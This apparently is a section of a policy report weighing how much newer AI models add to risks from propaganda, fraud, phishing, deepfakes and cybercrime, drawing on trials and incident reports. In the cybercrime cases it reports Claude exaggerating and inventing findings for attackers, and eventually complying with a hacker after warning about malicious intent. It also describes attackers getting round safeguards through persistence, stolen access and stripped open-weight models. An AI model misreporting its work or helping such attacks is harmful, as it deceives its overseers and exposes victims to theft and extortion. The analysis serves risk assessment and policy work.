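Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found in one experiment that a short conversation made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The versions of the conversation that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Results were broadly consistent across models, and eight persuasion strategies had effects of between 16 and 24 points. Because this range was so narrow, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to see the material or engage with it at all. The researchers in all these trials could pay people to take part,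 which a propagandist usually can't.

### What real operations have achieved

One batch of Russian propaganda shows how much an account's existing audience affects a post's reach. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

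Views of six tweets generated from the same prompt varied by a factor of more than 2,600. By comparison, the newer version of GPT-4o was only about 1.4 times as persuasive as the older one. The sample is small, and people who view a tweet aren't necessarily persuaded by it, but no plausible improvement in the writing could make up for such a large difference in audience.

OpenAI reports that in October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user returned with a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports described a much larger programme with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and open-weight Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen.

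The campaign went ahead despite the refusal, but it had trouble finding an audience. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and the most popular image that OpenAI found on Pixiv, an art-sharing site, had 108 views. The user said that platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. OpenAI probably saw only part of the campaign, and a better plan might have worked better. Even so, the failure OpenAI could see was in distribution, and Chinese law enforcement had plenty of staff to work on that.

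OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for a campaign that stays within one community, to 6, for one that triggers a policy response or violence. None of the five operations that OpenAI exposed in May 2024 rated above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. In February 2026, however, OpenAI put two operations at the low end of category 4, meaning they had broken into mainstream media.

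Better models probably don't explain the higher ratings, although models improved a great deal between those dates. Both operations had little success on social media. They earned their ratings by getting articles onto news sites in Argentina and several African countries, a technique much older than chatbots. OpenAI may also have caught more ambitious operators.

A fake think tank that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 used other people's work and names to appear credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", and that few people saw them. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site also listed at least three current and former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations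 (CFR), none of whom had heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. The operation's Telegram channels did better than its posts, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

#### The October 2026 campaigns

The Russian and Iranian campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 reached further. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators set up a research centre in Latin America and recruited local staff who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The staff wrote much of the centre's material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

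The operatives used ChatGPT even more for writing reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). One report described what OpenAI considers the widest-reaching operation it has found. The operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed one event. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. The operatives sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done. But if this account is right, their widest reach came from impersonating an official body and depended little on a model's abilities.

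The Iranian campaign is the best evidence that AI can increase reach. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to improve their articles and write pitches to editors. They placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. But the social media comments they generated attracted few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write text that legitimate outlets would publish.

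So better writing gave these operators access to other people's readers. But Linvill was comparing them with operators who had no AI writing tools. Chatbots could already turn clumsy English into publishable prose well before the first of these articles appeared in July 2025, so the newest model probably didn't make the difference. Good writing wasn't always necessary either, since one fake author posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that anyone can join.

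Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, so it would miss an operation that ran entirely on open-weight models, however large.

### Could AI agents supply the audience?

These operators used AI mainly to write, translate and do clerical work. An AI agent, a model that carries out many steps on its own, could also run an account for months, replying to people and slowly building a following. Thousands of agents could hold the long conversations that work so well in trials. Having people hold that many conversations would take far more staff than most operators can afford.

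Older models can write the individual posts in an influence operation. The strongest reason to think a frontier model could still add to the danger is that small gains in reliability add up over a long task like running a convincing account for months. Withholding a new model could therefore limit how many people an operator reaches, even if it didn't affect the quality of each message.

Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. These reports are not evidence that the method wins over many people or that it needs the newest models.

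The way content is written can also help it spread. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes a model with only 2 billion parameters that researchers had trained to maximise engagement. It was better than both ChatGPT-4o and a model with 70 billion parameters at generating content that spread through a social network. If that holds on real platforms, AI could increase reach through its writing alone, and a small, specially trained model might be enough.

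More accounts don't always bring more readers, as the Chinese campaign showed. Platforms can demand proof of identity and remove fake accounts, and better agents would have to get past those checks for months to build an audience. They would also compete with one another for limited attention. The trial conversations in which AI beat expert humans lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people are likely to talk politics with a stranger for that long without being paid.

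Because persuasion fades, an operator who wants a lasting effect would probably have to contact the same people repeatedly, which agents could do cheaply. But Hackenburg and colleagues list as an open question whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. A trial that followed people through months of contact with an older and a newer model would be much more informative than another comparison of single conversations.

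Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and they start those conversations themselves. They are a large audience for AI persuasion, but the companies that run the chatbots control access to them. A propagandist could exploit that audience only by gaining influence over one of those chatbots, and access to a more capable model wouldn't give them that influence.

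## Fraud and faked identities

Unlike a propagandist, who needs a large audience, a fraudster can make a living from a few victims. The fraudster has to reach someone, win their trust and collect their money. AI has made the first two steps much cheaper, but it has helped less with collecting the money.

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer befriends a stranger online, chats with them for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where they force trafficked people to do the chatting. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders and maps how one operation of about 300 people divided the work. About 87% of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust. The other 13% included the managers who got victims to pay and the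 people who laundered the money.

Starting in late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders from scam syndicates about AI, and all of them said ChatGPT was part of the daily work. Workers used it to polish their messages, draft replies and write in languages they didn't speak. Most insiders also described short video calls in which software replaced the worker's face with the one from the fake profile. But the syndicates still handed each victim to a senior person before the large payments, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of preparation.

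Collecting the money may not involve a computer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists about 725 complaints about scams in which couriers collected gold from victims, with losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. A better chatbot might help persuade a victim to buy the gold, but a person still has to collect it.

### Phishing trials

SaferAI's simulated experts expected AI to help amateur phishing more than any other attack they considered. Researchers have tested part of that prediction by sending harmless phishing emails to real people and counting how many clicked the link.

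In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers from universities into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. Ordinary spam got 12% of its recipients to click, compared with 54% for both an email by human experts and emails that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote without help. The rate was 56% when a person could correct the AI's emails before they were sent.

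With about 25 people in each group, chance could move any of the higher rates by 20 percentage points either way. The comparison also favored the AI, which researched each recipient and wrote to them individually, while the human experts wrote one email for their whole group. Researching and writing each email by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes per person. The trial therefore shows that AI matched an expert who writes one good email for many people, but not how it compares with an expert who studies each target.

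*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) compared phishing emails written by people and by models in a trial with 7,741 people at a university. The researchers ran small open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025 on their own hardware. Generic emails got about 4% of people to click, whether a person or a model wrote them. Emails that the models tailored to each recipient got 10.0%, and emails that people tailored by hand got 24.2%. The hand-tailored group had only 100 people, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

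Czybik and colleagues also give the results of an earlier trial with GPT-4, *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), which makes it possible to set three kinds of model side by side:

| Model | People in the trial | Clicked on AI's emails | Clicked on human experts' emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 112 | Up to 44% | Up to 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 101 | 54% | 54% |
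| Small open-weight models | 7,741 | 10.0% | 24.2% |

AI-written phishing emails caught up with those of human experts between the GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet trials, mostly because the experts' emails did worse. Their click rate fell by 25 points, while the AI's rose by only about 10. The two trials also used different emails and different people.

Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI emails from 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25% of those from 2023, which is another reason to think that newer models are better. But this is the researchers' own opinion of the writing and doesn't measure how many people it fooled. All the 2023 percentages are multiples of 25, which suggests that there were very few emails to judge. The journal version of the trial, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), explains that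 101 people were too few to compare the click rates of different models. None of these trials randomly assigned people to receive emails from an older or a newer model, so they can't show whether newer models get more clicks.

The small models in the university trial did worst with the people they could find the most information about, who clicked about half as often as the others. When the models had more material, they paraphrased it and lost the details that make an email feel personal. A more capable model would probably handle long notes better, and Czybik and colleagues got better profiles of recipients from ChatGPT in a small side test.

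But an older model can close this gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024. If open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, as the International AI Safety Report estimated, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by mid-2025. Withholding a model in December 2026 would therefore do little to stop fraudsters from producing writing of that quality.

AI's larger contribution to phishing is probably to lower its cost. Czybik and colleagues paid about 3 cents for each tailored email, while writing 100 by hand took nearly 12 hours. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. They also cite earlier research which found phishing so unrewarding that only people very willing to take risks would try it. Cheap tailoring could therefore bring in new criminals as well as help existing ones. However, small, old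 models can already tailor emails cheaply. The trials also ended when the recipient clicked, whereas a real criminal still needs the victim to give up a password or make a payment that the bank doesn't block.

Defenders may have more to gain from a better model. The university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 test emails. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms on 18 legitimate ones. That is promising, but 18 emails is a small sample. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate email in ten, which no company would accept, would still raise no false alarms on 18 emails about 15% of the time.

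### Help with planning a fraud

A fraudster might also ask a model for advice. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of this, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. Mai, Gausen and colleagues put a series of 12 requests to each of 14 models. The requests covered romance scams, impersonating a chief executive and identity theft, from planning to avoiding detection. A separate model graded more than 20,000 responses from 1 to 6 on how ready they were to use, and also graded how far they went beyond what a web search would provide.

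The responses scored 1 or 2 on readiness for use in 88.5% of cases, meaning the model refused or gave generic information. Mai and colleagues found no clear pattern of larger or newer models scoring higher.

A model that refuses gets the same grade as one that doesn't know the answer, so this may not be saturation. When the requests did not state a criminal purpose, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest predicted readiness score, 1.45, and a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed had the highest, 3.26. Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than this small 2024 model, but it scored lower because it was less willing to help. Newer models may well know more about fraud and also refuse more often, in which case the two changes would cancel out in the scores.

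Among the models that could reason before answering, responses with more reasoning gave more help, so ability may still matter. But a refusal usually takes less reasoning than a detailed plan, so the extra reasoning may reflect willingness to help rather than improve the advice.

To measure ability alone, researchers would have to remove the safeguards from several generations of model and give them all the same test. Even that test would show only what models write, and a fraudster who already has a working script may need no advice. Mai and colleagues had only two models without safeguards, both small. They also relied on experts to judge what a person could find with a search engine, and didn't test it.

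Whether to withhold a model depends partly on its safeguards. A new closed model that reliably refuses harmful requests may help a fraudster less than an old open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The new model's greater ability would become a problem if its safeguards failed or its developer released the weights.

### AI's share of reported losses

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than in 2024. For the first time, it also counted complaints that involved AI. There were 22,364 of these, about 2% of the total, and they accounted for $893 million, or 4% of the losses. The share varies by type of fraud:

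| Type of fraud | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (posing as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment) | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergencies | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
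| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| Employment | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |

These shares probably understate how often fraudsters use AI. They depend on what victims report, and the FBI notes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise AI was involved. Few people can tell when a chatbot has polished the messages they receive. If every romance-baiting compound resembles those that Gressel and colleagues studied, the true share for that kind of fraud could be close to 100%.

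The same figures could overstate the harm that AI adds. A scammer who uses a chatbot to write a message might have succeeded without it. Some victims may mention AI because the fraudster sold them a fake AI investment. The FBI has only one year of figures, so nobody can yet compare AI-related losses with the release of new models.

Trends in complaints can also mislead. The FBI received about 300,000 complaints about phishing and similar deception in 2023, when chatbots were new, and 191,561 in 2025. Over the same period, such complaints from people over 60 rose from 2,856 to 48,064. A change in how people report phishing, or in how the FBI records it, is more likely to explain both trends than a change in crime.

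British banks report a rise in the kinds of fraud that depend on persuasion. According to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026), losses from payments that victims made themselves rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. These included investment fraud losses, which rose by 40%, to £221.5 million. Losses from unauthorised payments fell by 5%. These figures are consistent with AI making scammers more convincing, but also with banks getting better at stopping stolen cards.

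The British totals don't separate fraud that used AI from other fraud. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) also counts a case only if someone lost money, so if AI had doubled attempts and banks had blocked all the extra ones, the number of cases would not have changed.

### Cloned voices and false faces

Some criminals copy the voice of a victim's relative, then call to say that the relative has had an accident or is under arrest. The FBI calls these "distress" scams, and victims reported losing more than $5 million to the AI-assisted kind in 2025. The copy can be imperfect because the call is short, a phone line hides small flaws, and a frightened parent is unlikely to listen for them. The US Federal Trade Commission warned the public about cloned voices in March 2023, so voice generators from that time were evidently good enough to cause concern. A newer generator might fool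 a few more people, but the criminal still has to find the right family and get the money before someone calls the real relative.

Live video is harder to fake. The FBI describes job interviews in which the applicant's lips didn't match the voice, or a cough came at the wrong moment. A better generator could remove those flaws. But the software of 2024 and 2025 worked well enough for the compound workers to make video calls routinely, partly because the workers kept the calls short.

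Getting a job under a false identity is the clearest case where a more capable language model could help a fraudster. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) cites evidence that North Koreans with little coding ability have used AI to hold engineering posts at large American companies. A false face may get someone through the interview, but they then have to write working code for months. A frontier model could help an impostor keep a job they would lose if they relied on an older model.

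### Sexual deepfakes

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open-weight models to be considerable for sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images or videos of real people. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed, had reached a similar conclusion in *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023). It confirmed that nearly 3,000 AI-generated images from a single dark-web forum broke UK law. Offenders could legally download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them, so withholding a newer image generator can't take that ability away.

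AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse spread later than still images. The foundation counted 13 such videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better generators probably account for much of that rise, though wider use may explain some of it. Withholding those generators might have delayed the harm from video, but the chance to do the same for still images had passed years earlier.

In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish sexual images of the victim. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of it in 2025 and says that the criminal sometimes only claims to have such an image. A better image generator wouldn't help a criminal whose bluff already works. Of all 89,129 extortion complaints that year, 1,764 mentioned AI, though victims may not know whether AI was involved.

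The European Union has restricted how AI is used rather than which models are allowed. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. An amendment that took effect in July introduced the ban, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

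A limit on the newest models would not have affected these apps, because they can run on old image generators. The ban applies regardless of the model's age. It can't stop someone from running a generator on a private computer, but many people who would use a simple app wouldn't go to that trouble. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

### Agents that talk to many victims

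The best argument that newer models will matter for fraud is that some scams depend on long conversations. A worker in a scam compound can chat with a few dozen people at most, while an AI agent could talk to thousands for weeks. The agent would have to remember what it had told each victim and stay in character throughout. As with running a fake social media account for months, a frontier model might succeed where an older one would make mistakes that expose it.

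Gressel and colleagues tested such an agent. They recruited volunteers for a study of online relationships and asked them to exchange messages with two strangers for a week. The volunteers didn't know that one stranger was a person and the other was an AI agent. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the agent's messages. Both strangers followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

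Of the 22 people who finished, 10 (46%) did what the agent asked and 4 (18%) did what the human asked. With so few people, the size of the agent's advantage is very uncertain, and the agent and the human also recommended different apps. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their targets. Volunteers trusted the agent more and sent it most of their messages, and several described it as a good listener. As in the persuasion trials, part of the AI's advantage may have come from giving people more attention than a busy human could.

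The trial is good evidence that an agent can keep up a false identity for a week. It is weaker evidence on whether this needs a frontier model, because Gressel and colleagues did not compare older and newer models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025 and was far behind the frontier by December 2026. If open-weight models are still less than a year behind the frontier, criminals can now download one about as good as Sonnet 3.7. A newer model could still do better over several months, which is how long some of these scams last, but nobody has tested that.

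The insiders said syndicates had not automated the chatting mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. This cost advantage shrinks as older models become cheaper to run. Police raids may also push syndicates to automate, because software doesn't require a compound of workers whom police could arrest.

A frontier model might add most at the stage of getting the victim to pay. Insiders said that this stage requires improvising and reading the victim's mood carefully, and that syndicates trust only their most skilled people with it. An agent that could do it as well as they do would remove a bottleneck that older models have not. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep that job even as the earlier conversations are automated. Their trial doesn't test this, since installing a free app is a much smaller request than handing over one's savings.

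## Everyday cybercrime with models already in circulation

Most criminals who break into computer networks use known methods. They log in with stolen passwords, exploit flaws that the software's maker has fixed but the victim hasn't, and run tools that other people wrote. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from the year to October 2025. About 31% began with a software flaw and 13% with misused login details. Organisations had fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as already used by attackers, and the median repair took 43 days.

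AI has so far mostly helped criminals do more of what they already did. Verizon examined malicious software that people had written with AI. The median example used a technique already found in 55 known programs, and less than 2.5% used a technique found in at most one. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", but added that this might already be out of date, according to Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says*.

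AI can make ordinary attacks faster. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI has helped attackers cut the time they need to start using a known flaw from months to hours. This is a large gain because the typical victim takes 43 days to repair the flaw. But a newer model that cut the time from five hours to one would lengthen the attacker's opportunity by less than half a percent. More speed probably already adds little against slow victims, though it could still matter against the few that repair flaws within a day.

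### RAND's trial and retest

AI might also enable cyberattacks by people who couldn't carry them out before. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial of this, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people tried to break into practice systems. Some were novices and others had technical training, in some cases in cybersecurity. Only half were allowed to use AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released between February and August 2025.

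Each of the three exercises covered an attack from start to finish. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the two harder exercises, with or without AI. Among participants who completed an exercise, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

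Aguirre and colleagues found most of these differences statistically insignificant, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. If about half of the participants were novices, only about 40 novices had AI and 40 didn't. Chance alone could then produce an 18-point gap as often as one time in ten. The harder exercises are even weaker evidence of how much AI helps, because a model can help people get much further into an attack without any of them finishing it.

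AI helped novices most with the first questions in each exercise. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. The same models might have helped more without safeguards, since half of the people with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the same exercises to two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. This time the models worked through Claude Code, a tool that lets them write and run programs themselves. They solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when a program got stuck.

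This is strong evidence that ordinary attacks had not saturated in 2025. Almost everyone who attempted the exercises with a 2025 chatbot failed, but by April 2026 a publicly available agent could complete them easily. However, the retest changed the tool as well as the model. Claude Code already existed in 2025, and some older models might have done much better in it than as chatbots. Researchers would have to run the older models in Claude Code to separate the two effects.

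The retest was also easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the systems, and Sperisen and colleagues saw one model take advantage of progress that another had left on a system. They expect tests of this kind to saturate soon and want future ones to include active defenders. On these exercises, a model from December 2026 could do little more than reduce the $20 cost. Withholding that model wouldn't stop a novice from using the public models from April.

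Two smaller studies disagree about who gains most from AI. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at simple hacking tasks, and those with AI-written code got nearly one step further on average. But Hack The Box, which sells cybersecurity training, found that AI agents helped experienced teams in a hacking contest, while less skilled teams did worse with them (reported in IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, 2026). The contest had 120 teams with AI and 958 without, and the teams weren't randomly assigned, so the weaker teams that chose AI may have differed from those that didn't. Still, users can lose a lot of time if they can't tell that an agent has gone wrong. If newer agents need less correction, novices would gain more from them than experts would.

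### The cost of an attack

AI may help even an attacker who could already break into a company, by reducing the work involved. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations have been safe only because skilled attackers are scarce. A software company with 50 employees may have weak defences, but an expert can earn more by attacking someone else. If AI does the slow, specialised parts of the work, the expert can attack both, even if the model can't carry out a whole attack itself.

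Irregular sells security testing to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in people taking this danger seriously. Its evidence is that frontier models have begun to solve expert-level tasks in its own tests, including one that required forging digital signatures. It gives no prices and doesn't show that criminals have moved on to smaller targets.

The cost of labour can determine whether a ransomware attack on a small firm is profitable. In SaferAI's risk model, ransomware gangs without AI had a 6.4% chance of technical success against a small firm. In Verizon's data, 31% of ransomware victims paid, and the median payment was about $140,000. Multiplying these figures gives a rough average income of $2,800 per attempt. At that income, an attempt that took $5,000 of skilled labour would lose money on average, while one that took $500 would be very profitable. The true average for small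 firms is probably lower, since they have less money to pay with.

Cheaper models can cut the cost of cybercrime only so far, because people still have to negotiate with victims and launder the money. If an attempt costs $500 and the AI accounts for $20 of that, a model at half the price saves only 2%. To save much more, a more capable model would have to take over some of the remaining human work or succeed more often.

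*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) proposes measuring how much a model reduces the resources needed for each phase of an attack. It draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google. It found that existing tests concentrate on exploiting software flaws and often overlook other phases where AI could save attackers a lot of work, such as scouting a target and avoiding detection. This omission matters for everyday crime, where breaking in may be easier than the other phases.

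### Documented attacks, 2025–2026

Published cases show what attackers have done with AI in practice. Whether an older model would be enough for the same attacks depends partly on the date, since an open-weight model that was too weak for a job in 2025 may have a successor that can do it now.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a person in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have written it without Claude. The seller first advertised it in January 2025. If the seller already depended on Claude then, a model from 2024 was good enough to write it, and open-weight models have very probably passed that level since. Criminals also sold ransomware long before chatbots existed, so the customers could have bought it elsewhere.

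**Espionage in Vietnam, to mid-2025.** In the same report, Anthropic describes a skilled Chinese attacker who used Claude for nine months as an adviser and programmer. The attacker appears to have broken into major Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Someone with these skills could probably have done much of the work with an older model, though more slowly. Anthropic doesn't estimate how much time Claude saved.

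In summer 2025, one criminal used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used it to break into networks, sort the stolen data and decide how much to demand, sometimes more than $500,000. Claude made tactical and strategic decisions, but the criminal supplied preferred methods and so was probably not a novice. A chatbot from 2023 could have given advice but couldn't have run the operation. An open-weight model from late 2026 might be able to run it, but this case isn't evidence either way.

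Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes a September 2025 campaign against about 30 targets to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people mostly chose targets and approved the important steps. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

The group relied overwhelmingly on free security tools, so Claude provided extra labour more than new methods. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so people had to check its results. An older model would probably have made more of these mistakes, and a newer one might need less checking. A state can also hire people to do the work, so it needs a good model less than a lone criminal does.

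Nine Mexican government agencies were breached between December 2025 and February 2026. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) puts the number of stolen citizen records at 195 million. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude Code executed about 75% of the remote commands. It describes a single hacker, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) describes a small group. Neither article establishes how skilled the attackers were.

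The attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was eight months old when the attacks began, so at least part of the work didn't need the newest model. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a report that Claude warned the user about malicious intent before eventually complying. An open-weight model without safeguards would have complied from the start. The attacker's persistence with Claude suggests that it was better or more convenient than the free alternatives, but those might also have worked.

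AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking criminal or very small group, with low to medium skill, broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. The attacker got in through weak passwords and used at least two commercial AI services to plan attacks and write programs. A repost identifies the services as Claude and DeepSeek. If that is right, one of the two companies, DeepSeek, publishes open-weight models.

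In this case, an older model would probably have been enough to get in, because the victims had left basic security gaps. The attacker usually failed against better-protected systems and moved on to easier ones. AWS found that the attacker couldn't adapt when conditions differed from the AI's plan. A newer agent that could adapt by itself might have broken into some of the better-protected systems.

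Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several later operations, up to August 2026. A lone French-speaking hacktivist used stolen access to Claude to attack 42 political and related organisations, and broke into at least 14. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole data belonging to about 200 customers of one software provider, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A group linked to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and automated much of its operation. According to Anthropic, none of these operations depended on an entirely new technique, but AI did work that once required a team.

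The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models. So these attacks didn't need the most capable models of their time, though stronger models might still have helped. Anthropic's stricter safeguards on Fable and Mythos may have kept attackers away. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, without success. That group, at least, thought a newer model was worth the effort, either to use or to sell.

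### Misuse that leaves no record

Nearly all of these cases involve Claude, and Anthropic reported most of them. They don't show that criminals prefer Claude to open-weight models, because misuse of downloaded models is harder to observe. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminals use AI to break into networks, 60 with downloaded models and 40 with closed ones. If developers catch and report a quarter of the 40, and nobody can observe the other 60, the public will hear of ten cases, all involving closed models. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used, though it expects similar misuse of other frontier models.

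Cases that outsiders discover have a different bias. Researchers learned about the Mexican attack because the attacker's conversations with AI were accessible online. AWS could study the firewall attacks in detail because the attacker had left plans and stolen data on a public server. A more careful attacker, running an open-weight model on a private machine, would have left neither kind of evidence.

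The published cases are also unusually serious. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones for its September 2026 report. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample, the 832 banned accounts mentioned earlier. About 69% of these users had asked for help developing tools such as malware, but only 6.5% had used AI to move through a network after breaking in. Even this sample probably leans towards heavier users, because it includes only accounts with enough detail to classify.

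Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of their study year and 56% in the second. More capable models could explain the rise, but the researchers say better detection may have contributed. They compare accounts by date rather than by model, so the figures don't measure how much a newer model added.

Verizon's breach data include attacks regardless of which model the criminal used, so they are less biased. But an investigator who finds a malicious program on a victim's server usually can't tell which model wrote it. Verizon's figures on how attackers use AI come partly from Anthropic too. According to the blogger jcmunera, they cover 793 people who misused Claude, fewer than 1% of whom were rated high or critical risk. So they can't serve as an independent check on Anthropic's account, and they don't cover people who use downloaded models.

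## Finding new software flaws and running long intrusions

Criminals who exploit a flaw that the software's maker has already fixed depend on victims who are slow to install the fix. A flaw that the maker doesn't know about is more dangerous, because no fix exists and even a careful organisation is exposed. An attacker first has to find such a flaw, often in a program with many thousands of files, and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The attacker may also have to combine several flaws if each gives only a little access.

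A long intrusion takes many steps that depend on earlier ones. An intruder who has broken into one computer has to work through the network, machine by machine, to reach anything valuable. A frontier model should therefore have a larger advantage in a long intrusion than in writing phishing emails.

### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Researchers measure this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

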